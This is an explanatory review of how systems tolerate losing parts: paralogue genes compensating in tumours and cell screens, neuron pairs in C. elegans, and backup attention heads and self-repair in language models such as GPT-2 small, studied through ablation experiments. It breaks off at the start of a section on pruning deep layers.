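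Tumours lost single copies of genes with paralogues no more often than those of other genes, which is evidence against genes with paralogues simply being easier to delete. Among genes with paralogues, those that most cell lines need were much less likely to be missing from tumours. Both results fit the view that selection tolerates the loss of many paralogues.

They do not show that the surviving paralogue is the reason. De Kegel and Ryan point out that many paralogues work only in particular tissues or stages of development, so a tumour may not need them. Genes that matter less may also be more likely to survive duplication. The best evidence would be a shortage of tumours that have lost both members of a pair, but such losses are too rare to analyse. Among pairs on different chromosomes with no known role in driving cancer, only two were lost together in any tumour in the larger collection.

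### What happens to the surviving protein

A surviving paralogue might already make enough protein to do both jobs, or its protein might become more abundant after the other gene is lost. In *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025) looked for such increases in human cells with one gene knocked out. They confirmed that 23 knockouts had reduced the intended protein, then tested 46 gene pairs. The paralogue's protein rose in 14 pairs and fell in three. This result probably overstates how common increases are, because the researchers favoured genes known or suspected to have a synthetic lethal partner.

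They then analysed 930 tumours, comparing those that had lost one copy of a gene with those that had both. The paralogue's protein was more abundant in the tumours with the loss in 603 of 5,128 tests (12%) and less abundant in 532 (10%). The decreases show that paralogues can depend on each other. For example, the proteins GMPPA and GMPPB bind together to function, and tumours that had lost a copy of GMPPB also had less GMPPA, perhaps because GMPPA is less stable without GMPPB.

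The odds of being synthetic lethal were about 2.5 times as high for pairs with increases as for pairs without a significant change. The pairs with increases also tended to share more binding partners. Venkatesh and colleagues propose that when one protein disappears, its paralogue replaces it in protein complexes. Cells often destroy surplus proteins that have not joined a complex, so the paralogue could become more abundant without the cell making more of it. SMARCA4 fits this explanation because its protein level rose after the loss of SMARCA2 but its RNA level did not.

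The researchers did not measure whether the surviving proteins had gained binding partners. An earlier yeast study that did measure this found gains and losses about equally often. The order of events in the tumours is also uncertain, since a cell that already had plenty of one protein might have been better able to survive losing its paralogue.

Most tests showed no significant change in either direction. This does not rule out redundancy, because the paralogue may already have been abundant enough to compensate. But the lost gene may also have been unnecessary in that tumour, or an unrelated gene may have compensated for the loss.

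### How many tolerated losses paralogues can explain

Shen and colleagues estimated how common compensation by paralogues is in humans. They use "compensation" broadly, for any pair whose joint loss does more harm than expected, so their estimate includes redundancy. They knocked out 678 pairs in a colon cancer line and a relatively normal line of immune cells, and 42 pairs (6.2%) interacted in at least one line, but only 12 in both.

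They then combined their results with four earlier screens, covering 19 cell lines in total. In a typical line, about 4% of paralogue pairs interacted, compared with about 1.7% of randomly chosen gene pairs in other surveys. Across ten lines, 10–14% of paralogue pairs interacted in at least one. Earlier studies had found interactions in about 30% of paralogue pairs in yeast and 11% in worms, though with different methods. The researchers conclude that compensation by paralogues is "not prevalent in humans".

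The percentage of genes with a backup can be higher than the percentage of pairs that interact, because one gene can have several paralogues. Among genes that have any, the median number is three. If each paralogue had an independent 4% chance of interacting with the gene, the chance of at least one interaction would be about 12%. At 12% each, the middle of the range for ten lines, it would be about 32%. Most such genes would still have no detectable backup among their paralogues.

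The tumour data are also evidence against the claim that redundancy between paralogues explains most tolerated losses. About a third of the genes missing from at least one tumour have no paralogue. If genes with paralogues had been lost at the same 35% rate as genes without them, about 3,680 would have been missing from at least one tumour, instead of 4,253. The difference of about 570 is only 9% of all the genes missing from at least one tumour. The estimate is rough, because genes with paralogues may differ from other genes in how much cells need their functions.

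Neither calculation settles the question for healthy people. The screens have covered only about 6% of more than 80,000 human paralogue pairs, and researchers often chose pairs they expected to interact. The screens also measure how cells grow in a dish, which can miss functions that matter only in a whole body. Shen and colleagues found, with marginal statistical support, that the most consistently interacting pairs tend to be active together before birth, when a backup could protect development.

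Unrelated genes may also back each other up, since they made up 33 of the 105 interacting pairs in Thompson and colleagues' screen. On present evidence, we can't assume that a paralogue has taken over just because someone is healthy without a gene.

### Why a list of dispensable genes is not a list of safe combinations

A list of dispensable genes doesn't show which ones can safely be lost together, even if only a modest number have backups. Rock1 and Rock2 could both correctly appear on such a list for mice, which can survive losing either one, at least in part because each gene compensates for the loss of the other. But mouse embryos that lack both genes die.

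Catalogues such as the one from Genes & Health mostly record what happens when people lose one gene and keep its paralogues. The 2,991 genes in that catalogue form about 4.5 million pairs, and the study is far too small to test most of them. If 1 person in 10,000 lacks one gene and 1 in 10,000 lacks another, only about 1 in 100 million should lack both by chance. Among 44,028 people, the expected number lacking both is 0.0004, so finding nobody who lacks both would not show whether the combination is fatal.

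The same problem affects the use of knockouts to predict drug safety. If a person is healthy without one gene, that doesn't show that a drug is safe when it also blocks the protein made by the gene's paralogue. The cancer drug trametinib, for example, inhibits both MEK1 and MEK2. Esmaeili Anvar and colleagues note that single-gene screens had not identified MEK proteins as critical for the growth of cancer cells.

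Cancer researchers hope to exploit this difference between single and joint losses. Some tumours have lost both copies of SLC25A37, so a drug that blocks its paralogue, SLC25A28, might harm them while sparing cells that still have SLC25A37. Harle and colleagues report that mice without the equivalent of SLC25A28 are normal apart from cataracts in some, so these tumours may need a gene that the rest of the body can nearly do without.

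### A similar prediction for neurons in a worm

The same pattern can occur in a nervous system. In earlier experiments on the worm *C. elegans*, removing both the AVA and AVD classes of neurons stopped the worm from moving backwards, but removing either class alone did not.

Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, used the worm's wiring diagram to predict other cases. They simulated removing each of the 38,781 possible pairs among 279 neurons and calculated how many muscles the worm could still control independently. They predicted that removing any one of 5,428 pairs would reduce this number, but nearly all of these pairs included a neuron whose removal was harmful by itself. Only 57 consisted of two neurons that each seemed dispensable alone.

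The neurons VA09 and VA10 are one such pair. Two muscles receive signals from only these neurons and two others, and the four probably carry three independent signals. Removing either one leaves at least two signals, enough to control the two muscles separately, but removing both probably leaves only one.

These are predictions about control, not observations of worms, and they depend on a simplified model of how neurons work. A test of every pair would miss some of the predicted cases. For example, four other muscles receive signals from six neurons. The worm should be able to lose any two of the six and still control each muscle independently, but losing any three would leave only three signals for four muscles.

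## GPT-2's name-copying heads and their backups

Researchers have to destroy a worm's neurons to test such predictions, but in a language model they can ablate any combination of attention heads and rerun the same text. They have done this most thoroughly for unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small predicts the right name in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

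### The circuit found in 2022

A language model gives every possible next word a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The margin is the right name's score minus the other name's, so a margin of m makes the right name e^m times as probable as the other. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small had an average margin of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

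Wang and colleagues attributed most of this ability to a circuit, a subset of components that work together on a task. It has 26 heads and three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this signal to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Three name-copying heads take information mostly from "Mary" and raise its score.

The researchers checked that the heads in the third step copy names. They calculated what each head would output if it took information from a single name, and that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time. For an average head, the figure was below 20%. Two other heads instead lower the score of the name they read.

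They then ablated all three name-copying heads, replacing each output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The margin fell by only 5%, although they had expected the circuit to fail. Other heads now had a large direct effect on the output, and the researchers labelled the top eight backups. In the intact model, only four of the eight closely resembled the main heads. Of the rest, two copied both names equally and two favoured the wrong name.

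The intact model's performance would not have revealed these backups. A simpler circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit differed from it by 0.46. Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike when researchers ablate the same heads in both. The 26-head circuit met this criterion for random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09. The model must have had other ways of doing the task that the circuit left out.

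In the same study, the researchers also removed MLPs, the blocks in each layer of GPT-2 that process each position in the text separately. The model still did the task well when they removed any single MLP except the first, but it could not do the task when they removed all the later ones together.

### What removing both groups costs

Gong and colleagues measured the heads again in 2026, using zero ablation and a single sentence template. The intact margin was 2.57.

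| Heads removed | Sum of the separate costs | Cost of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage of the single removals added together, while for random sets of eleven heads the combined damage is about equal to the sum. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30, or +0.72. A positive interaction indicates redundancy or compensation, as in synthetic lethality between genes. Other parts of the model also contribute, since without these eleven heads the margin is still 1.27 and the model prefers the right name 71% of the time.

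To separate redundancy from compensation, Gong and colleagues calculated how much each group of heads adds directly to the margin before and after the loss:

| Heads | Intact model | Main heads removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |

The eight backups' contribution roughly triples, so they are compensating. But the other 133 heads change by just as much in total, so the backups explain only about half of the recovery. One of the two opposing heads probably accounts for some of the rest, because it is repeatedly among the heads whose direct contribution changes most.

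The researchers also removed the main heads while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, for a total drop of about 0.85, compared with 0.28 when the backups could respond.

The backups' contribution grows gradually as researchers remove the main heads. Ablating a backup lowers performance by 0.046 on average when all the main heads are in place, and by 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 when one, two and three are removed. Calling these backups "dormant" therefore exaggerates how inactive they are in the intact model.

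### How conditional co-ablation works

Gong and colleagues turned this before-and-after comparison into a search method, conditional co-ablation. The researcher supplies a set S of main components. For every other component u, the method measures the effect of removing u from the intact model and the effect of removing u once S has gone. The score is the growth in the effect:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_S+u) − E(z_0 − z_u)

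Here z_0 is the list of logits for all 50,257 entries in the model's vocabulary, and the subscripts show what has been removed. E measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, with each entry weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the test sentences. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor E. Computing the score doesn't require knowing the right answer. Scoring the 141 heads other than the main three takes 283 evaluations of the test sentences beyond the initial one. These took under six seconds in total on one graphics processor.

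The proof that a dormant backup can look just like an irrelevant part uses a small constructed model with a main path, a backup b and an irrelevant part n:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)a] × w

The variable q is 1 while the main path is present and 0 after its removal. The variable a is defined the same way for the backup, and w is the push towards the right answer. The irrelevant part is as active as the backup, but it does not appear in the formula.

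When q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever a is, so neither removing b nor slightly changing its activity has any effect. The same is true of n, so any score based only on such measurements must rate b and n equally. When q = 0, the bracket equals a, so removing b loses all of w, while removing n still has no effect.

This proves only that such scores can fail. It assumes a perfectly dormant backup, but GPT-2's backups already contribute a little. It also covers only information about one part at a time, so a method that compares parts could still tell b from n.

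A second proposition explains what the growth consists of. If S is a single component, the change in u's effect is simply the interaction between the two. If S contains s and t, the change is

I(u, s) + I(u, t) + I(u, s, t)

where the last term is whatever the three pairwise interactions and the single effects do not explain. For the three interchangeable parts that a pairwise test would miss, this last term is 10, and removing two of them first reveals the full effect of the third. With three main heads there are seven such terms for each candidate, and the method obtains their total without measuring them one by one. Terms with opposite signs can cancel in that total.

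The higher-order terms mattered little in GPT-2. A version of the method that used only pairwise interactions found the backups almost as well as the full version.

### How well the method finds the backups

The researchers ranked the 141 candidate heads and calculated the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking has an average AUC of 0.5.

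| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating the head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based estimate from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablating the head after the main heads have gone | 0.758 |
| Similarity to the main heads' activity in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
| Change in direct contribution to the right name | 0.971 |

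Comparing the heads before and after the removal matters because measuring only afterward also picks up heads that were important all along. Making the same comparison with the gradient-based method raised its AUC from 0.665 to 0.938.

Ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the main heads gives 0.93 on the intact model, better than the earlier 0.665. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the ranking compares heads with one another. The method does require knowing which heads are the main ones.

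The comparison could be circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the main heads, which favors a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list from the intact model alone, choosing heads that read and copy the right name but contribute little to the margin. Three of its five heads are also on the original list. On the second list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and ablating heads singly scored 0.444, so the higher score of co-ablation does not depend on how the original list was made.

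Despite the high AUC, only four of the eight known backups ranked in the top eight, and about six ranked in the top 20. The other four heads in the top eight may also compensate, since the original list may be incomplete. When the researchers removed the top eight along with the main heads, the margin differed by an average of 0.99 from the margin after removing the known backups. For random sets of eight, the difference was 1.24, so the method was only modestly better than random selection by this measure.

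The best evidence that the ranking reflects a specific relationship comes from removing other heads first. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the researchers chose the 16 that best matched the main heads in damage caused, size of the change in the output and depth in the model. With these sets as S, the average AUC for the backups was 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Exposing the backups therefore requires removing the heads they back up, not just disrupting the model.

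### Tests on other tasks and models

Nobody has a comparable list of known backups for other models, so Gong and colleagues used indirect tests. They tested four groups of main heads in GPT-2 small, using three text formats for each group. After removing a group, they held each remaining head at its original output to measure how much its response to the removal had helped. In 11 of the 12 cases, heads with higher scores tended to help more, but the relationship was weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

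They then tested eight models from outside the GPT-2 family on repeated sequences. In each, they removed the four leading induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. They removed ten more heads chosen by a given method and measured the total damage. The table shows this damage as a multiple of the damage when the ten extra heads were random:

| Model | Conditional co-ablation | Single ablation | Next ten induction heads |
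|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.88 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Pythia-410M | 6.57 | 6.56 | 4.87 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4.98 | 3.94 | 3.74 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 4.60 | 8.76 | 6.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.99 | 2.74 | 2.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.46 | 3.15 | 3.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.80 | 2.55 | 4.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.89 | 3.82 | 1.84 |

Conditional co-ablation beat random choice in all eight models, but it beat taking the next induction heads in only five. A gradient-based method that used only the intact model did slightly better on average (6.86 against 6.70). The test cannot distinguish backups from heads that were already important, because it measures total damage rather than the growth in each head's effect. It shows that the method selects heads that matter for copying in many models, but not that those models have dormant backups.

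Joint ablation can also cause damage that appears only on some inputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes five small networks that must read their input in one of two ways, depending on a marker. In four of them, ablating components that carry this distinction made the network use one reading regardless of the marker. Such a network would look unharmed on inputs where that reading is correct.

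### The researcher must supply the first set

Conditional co-ablation looks for the components that take over when a given set of heads fails. It does not find that initial set, a limit that Gong and colleagues acknowledge. The set does not have to be complete, since supplying just one of the three main heads still gave an AUC of 0.94. But adding irrelevant heads to the correct three lowered the AUC, from 0.92 with one extra head to 0.74 with four.

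This matters most when trying to show that a head is dispensable. If ablating a head alone has no effect, it might still be a backup for a set of heads that nobody has identified. Checking every set of three among the other 143 heads would mean testing 477,191 sets, and the set it backs up might have more than three heads.

Structure in the weights could narrow the search. In a 2026 study separate from the 2022 work, Wang grouped GPT-2 small's heads into communities without first choosing a task. The community that supports sequence copying has 30 heads, including two of the three main name-copying heads. But using the whole community as S would include the kind of irrelevant heads that made the method less accurate.

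### Joint removals that cost less than expected

The second proposition also helps to explain results that look like the opposite of GPT-2's. If a researcher has already removed some parts, then

cost of removing u now = cost of removing u alone + its interactions with the parts already gone

For GPT-2's eight backups as a group, this is 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02. If the interactions are negative instead, removing u does less damage after the other removals than it would alone.

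Kendiukhov found this in Geneformer, the model trained on gene activity in single cells. The parts ablated were features, patterns of internal activity that a second network had been trained to extract. For each of eight sets of three features, Kendiukhov ablated the features alone and in every combination in 200 cells, and measured the change in later features. Of 5,000 combined effects, 94.1% were smaller than the sum of the three separate effects, 5.8% were about equal to it and 0.14% were larger. After two features had been removed, removing the third usually added almost nothing.

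Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy, with each feature carrying much the same information. But features acting in series would also produce this pattern, because if an early feature acts through a later one, removing either one does much of the same damage. A series arrangement is plausible here because each set had features from layers 0, 5 and 11, and the measurements came from layer 17.

The calculation can also produce this pattern when features do not interact, because it compares the size of the joint effect with the sum of the sizes of the separate effects and ignores their direction. If one feature raises a later feature's activity and another lowers it, removing both can leave that activity almost unchanged. Seven of the sets combined features with related functions, but the one that mixed DNA repair with cell division showed just as much overlap, which also counts against shared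 function as the explanation.

The results are good evidence that the features tested have overlapping effects. They do not show that Geneformer could do without any of them, because none of these measurements assessed how well the model performs a task.

### When removing more parts restores the answer

Negative interactions can be strong enough that removing more components helps. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, studied components much smaller than heads, including single units of the MLPs. For each prediction, Oskin ranked the components by how much they directly raised the predicted word's score, then removed the top one, the top two and so on. In 11–28% of the cases where the prediction changed, depending on the model, removing more components brought the original prediction back. This happened in all four models tested, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3.2 1B, though with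 only 25 to 37 such cases in each.

Suppose, for example, that the margin starts at 0.5, X adds 2 and Y adds 1, for a total of 3.5. If X is missing, a third part, Z, uses Y's output to boost the wrong answer by 3.

- Removing Y alone leaves 2.5, a cost of 1.
- Removing X alone leaves 0.5 + 1 − 3 = −1.5, a cost of 5, and the answer is now wrong.
- Removing both leaves 0.5, a cost of 3, and the answer is right again.

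The interaction is 3 − 5 − 1 = −3. Removing Y lowers performance by 1 in the intact system but raises it by 2 once X is gone, because removing Y also silences Z. Unlike GPT-2's backups, which support the right answer after a loss, Z works against it.

Oskin's explanation is similar. The components share many of their inputs, so removing the highest-ranked ones changes what the others compute, and the remaining components can compensate. But some of the restored predictions might have a simpler cause. A component can directly support an answer but harm it more through its effects on other components. Removing that component would then help even if nothing else had been removed.

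These reversals undermine a common shortcut for finding the smallest removal that changes a prediction, in which a researcher tests half of the ranked components, then half of the remaining range, and so on. The shortcut works only if a prediction that has changed stays changed as more components are removed. In Llama-3.2 1B, it overestimated the smallest removal by as many as 25 components. Reversals also affect claims of dispensability, because a model that gives the same answer without a large group of components may give a different one when only some of them are removed.

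## Self-repair in larger language models

Researchers first found backup components in GPT-2 small by testing it on one narrow kind of sentence. They have since found similar compensation in models more than 50 times as large, but they disagree about its cause. Some components may start compensating when another is removed, while others may have been counteracting that component all along and now have less to counteract.

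### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a model with 7 billion weights. They gave it unfinished factual sentences, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer's attention heads and MLP in two ways. The direct effect is how much a component's output adds directly to the score of the model's top word. The ablation effect is how far that score falls after resample ablation, which here replaces the component's output with outputs from other prompts.

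For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, the researchers measured every layer's direct effect again after an ablation. In their main example, they ablated all the attention heads in layer 18. The heads in layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer, while those in other layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs normally lower the top word's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less.

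They called the growth in layer 20 the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one, although the compensation was only partial. The model acquired this ability without dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns to manage without them.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, made smaller removals on more varied text. They ablated one head at a time in several families of models, using up to a million words and word fragments from a general training dataset. They also used resample ablation, with outputs from unrelated text, and calculated:

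self-repair = change in the correct word's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Most heads matter only occasionally, so the researchers studied the 2% of cases where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes self-repair more than made up for the lost effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect was almost useless for predicting how much an ablation would harm the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation, and identified two mechanisms that contribute to it.

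One is LayerNorm, a step that divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Let S be the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. For a head whose output no later head or MLP reads,

change in score ≈ (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × the head's direct effect

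Suppose the original score is 15, the head adds 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough figure because the percentages for individual words can be extreme.

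Rescaling helps less than the 30% suggests, because it also scales the scores of competing words. If the correct word led a rival by 3 in the same example, and the head did not affect the rival, the lead would change by 0.06 − 0.51 = −0.45, so rescaling would repair only about a tenth of the loss. Rescaling alone cannot change which word has the highest score.

The other mechanism involves neurons, the individual units of an MLP. Suppose a head adds 10 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and the one that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the text. For one head in a smaller model, no single neuron was among the ten largest contributors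 to the repair in more than 16% of cases.

Rushing and Nanda also suggest why a model might have backups even if it was never trained to survive damage. Each layer may improve on a provisional answer, so that a later head acts only if earlier heads have not already made the needed change. In support of this, GPT-2's backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, and they start copying names in the test sentences if they receive the input that normally goes to the main heads. But the researchers' impression was that the model does not compensate for the loss of some basic heads, including induction heads, so the idea would not apply to every component.

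### Counterweights and the dose scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair does have a single explanation: the compensating components already respond to the main component in the intact model, and ablation only makes this visible. They weakened the main component's signal gradually because removing it completely gives only one measurement, which could be the same whether a compensating component had suddenly become active or had been tracking the signal's strength all along.

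They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights on short statements that the models had to judge true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two main neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a series of values, which they described as doses, λ:

- At λ = 1, the neurons have their normal values for the statement.
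- At λ = 0, they are halfway between their values for the two partners, so they carry no information about which is true.
- At λ = −1, they have their values for the partner, so their signal is reversed.

At each dose, the researchers measured how much other components contributed to the margin in favour of the right verdict. They did this by giving a component the value it would take on the partner statement and recording how far the margin fell. They propose that the contribution follows a straight line:

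E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main neurons' signal, and γ is the strength of the response to that signal. If γ is negative, the component contributes more as the signal weakens, and the researchers call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, it passes the signal on, and they call it a relay. For one neuron in the Mistral model, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40:

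| Main neurons' signal | λ | This neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | −0.79 |
| Removed | 0 | −0.39 |
| Reversed | −1 | about 0 |

Removing the signal weakens this neuron's effect against the right verdict but does not reverse it. The neuron's contribution rises by 0.40 as a result, which can look like repair.

The researchers examined 81 components that the main neurons could influence, most of them single neurons and the rest mainly parts of attention heads. For 68 of these, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because the researchers chose components whose output raises or lowers the scores of words such as "true" and "fake".

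A reliable slope does not show that the response is a straight line, so the researchers fitted lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was within 9% of a component's range, and the lines explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. But the new doses lie between the old ones, so many smooth curves would also predict these results well, and slightly curved lines had considerably smaller errors. The response is therefore gradual and roughly proportional, at least between −1 and 1, the range covered by the neurons' natural values for each pair. Beyond a full reversal, it usually levels off.

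Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three components the researchers checked. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's figure of 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with another natural value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way deletion does.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on the name-copying task, varying the signal from two of the main heads. Seven of the ten heads in later layers followed the formula, and all seven were counterweights. The largest response, seven times the next largest, came from one of the two heads that lower the score of the name they read. Five of the other six were known backups.

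### New support or weaker opposition

An ablation leaves the weights unchanged, so they already determine how the other components will respond. The dispute is partly about whether a loss switches a backup on or the backup responds in proportion to the loss. A backup that switches on should contribute nothing until the main signal has weakened past some threshold, whereas a proportional response should change a little whenever the signal does. Ahmad and colleagues' results favour a proportional response, as does the finding that the effect of GPT-2's backups grows gradually as researchers remove the main heads one by one.

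But a component can respond proportionally and still be dormant in the intact model. If own is 5 and γ is −5, the component contributes 0 in the intact model (λ = 1) and 5 at λ = 0. The dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof would behave this way if its main path could weaken gradually. So the straight lines are not evidence against dormant backups in general. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out a component that barely responds to the main signal in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation.

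They could partly predict the size of γ from the models' weights, without running the models (rank correlations of 0.55–0.82). This is evidence that the connections exist before an ablation, but the connections to a backup with a threshold would exist beforehand too.

A counterweight can either support the answer or oppose it, because the word describes only the direction of the component's response. One part of an attention head in Mistral has an own value of 0.30 and a γ of −0.08, although a straight line fits it less well. According to the formula, it supports the right verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 after the main signal is gone, so it is a partial backup. The Mistral neuron in the table above opposes the right verdict with or without the main signal.

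A toy example shows how to tell the two apart. In each system below, the main part adds 10 to the margin, but losing it costs only 3 because a second part responds:

| | Second part opposes | Second part is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Second part's contribution in the intact system | −7 | 0 |
| Its contribution after the main part is gone | 0 | 7 |
| Cost of removing the main part | 3 | 3 |
| Cost of removing the second part | −7 | 0 |
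| Cost of removing both | 3 | 10 |
| Cost of removing the main part while holding the second at its original output | 10 | 10 |
| Interaction | +7 | +7 |

Both systems show the same self-repair, the same interaction, and the same result when the second part is held fixed. But removing both parts does more damage than removing the main part alone only if the second part is a backup. In GPT-2 small, removing the three main heads causes a drop of 0.28, and removing the eight backups as well causes a drop of 1.30. The backups must therefore provide real support after the main heads are removed, even if their response is gradual.

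This difference affects whether the main part can be called dispensable. If the second part only opposes the main part, the main part's net contribution is 3, and no other part can do its job. If the second part is a backup, losing the main part does little harm only while the backup remains.

Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment on Pythia-410M that removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier text, one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backups contributed more overall, and the opposition from heads that suppress copied words fell almost to zero.

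A second experiment tested whether the backups respond directly to the loss of the retrieval heads' output. The researchers subtracted that output only from the input to certain later heads. On average, the backups' contribution then stayed the same or fell slightly instead of increasing. Their response to a full ablation must therefore depend at least partly on changes elsewhere in the model.

### Why the replacement value matters

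The dose scale also helps to explain why zero, mean and resample ablation can give different answers about the same component. Let a be the component's value on a statement, a′ its value on the partner, m the midpoint between them and v the value that the researcher substitutes. The dose is then

λ = 2(m − v) ÷ (a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4:

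| Replacement | v | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean of the two | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resample from the true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Resample from the false statement | 2 | −1 | +1 |

Only mean ablation removes the signal from both statements. Zero is further from the neuron's "true" value than its normal "false" value is, so zero ablation pushes the model towards answering "false" every time. A researcher who tested only false statements might conclude that the neuron was unnecessary or even harmful. Resampling leaves the signal intact or reverses it, depending on which statement supplies the new value.

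Mean ablation is not always neutral either. If a component's values on two partners are close together, a small difference between the overall mean and their midpoint becomes a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found mean ablations with doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. In GPT-2 small, mean-ablating one main head gave doses outside the range from −1 to 1 for 8% of sentence pairs, and mean-ablating another did so for 40%.

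The choice of replacement for a head's output also affects rescaling. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M in the cases where it contributed most. Resample ablation shrank the residual stream in 91% of these cases, mean ablation in 99% and zero ablation in 100%. For another head in the model's last layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been supporting that word. No later head or MLP could have compensated, so rescaling must have caused the increase.

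Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can do damage. The replacement deletes the information the component carried about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, their method, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant that keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones. They find this constant by trial and adjustment, much as training finds a model's weights.

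No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than optimal ablation, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the damage from the best constant. On GPT-2 small's name-copying task, optimal ablation of the median component did 11% of the damage of zero ablation, 33% of that of mean ablation and 18% of that of resampling. Most of the damage that the usual methods measured therefore came from spoofing rather than from lost information.

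A drop in performance under optimal ablation is therefore good evidence that the model uses the component's information about the input. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because later components can still compensate and, as with mean ablation, the constant that replaces the component's output may itself be useful to the model.

Researchers also use patching, in which they replace a component's output on one input with its output on another chosen input and check whether the model's answer changes to match. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* proves that patching and ablation measure different quantities. A patch's effect depends on the difference between the component's outputs on the two inputs, while an ablation's effect depends on the size of its output on one of them.

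A part can look decisive under patching and dispensable under ablation even when no other part responds to its loss. For example, suppose a system adds the outputs of two parts and answers "yes" if the total is positive and "no" if it is negative. On input A each part outputs 1, for a total of 2, and on input B each outputs −½, for a total of −1. Patching either part's output from A into B gives 1 − ½ = ½, which changes the answer to "yes". Setting either part's output on B to zero leaves −½, so the answer is still "no".

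A similar disagreement appeared in a small model that had to look up values in a list. Patching the output of a single MLP changed the answer in 85% of test pairs, but ablating the corresponding weights left 57% of the answers correct.

The theory assumes that removing one part does not change what the others contribute. In 39 ablations of five small models, its predictions became less accurate as these changes grew (rank correlation −0.83). But the two-part example shows that a component can pass a patching test and the model can still work without it, even when there is no self-repair.

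## Pruned language models and the parts they seem not to need

Engineers often prune a trained language model, permanently deleting parts of it to save memory. Pruning provides the strongest evidence that trained models contain parts they can do without. When researchers ablate only a few heads or neurons, the model may still work because other parts serve as backups. Pruning can remove half of a model's layers at once, and if the model's test scores stay the same, the deleted layers cannot be compensating for one another.

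### Deleting the deep layers

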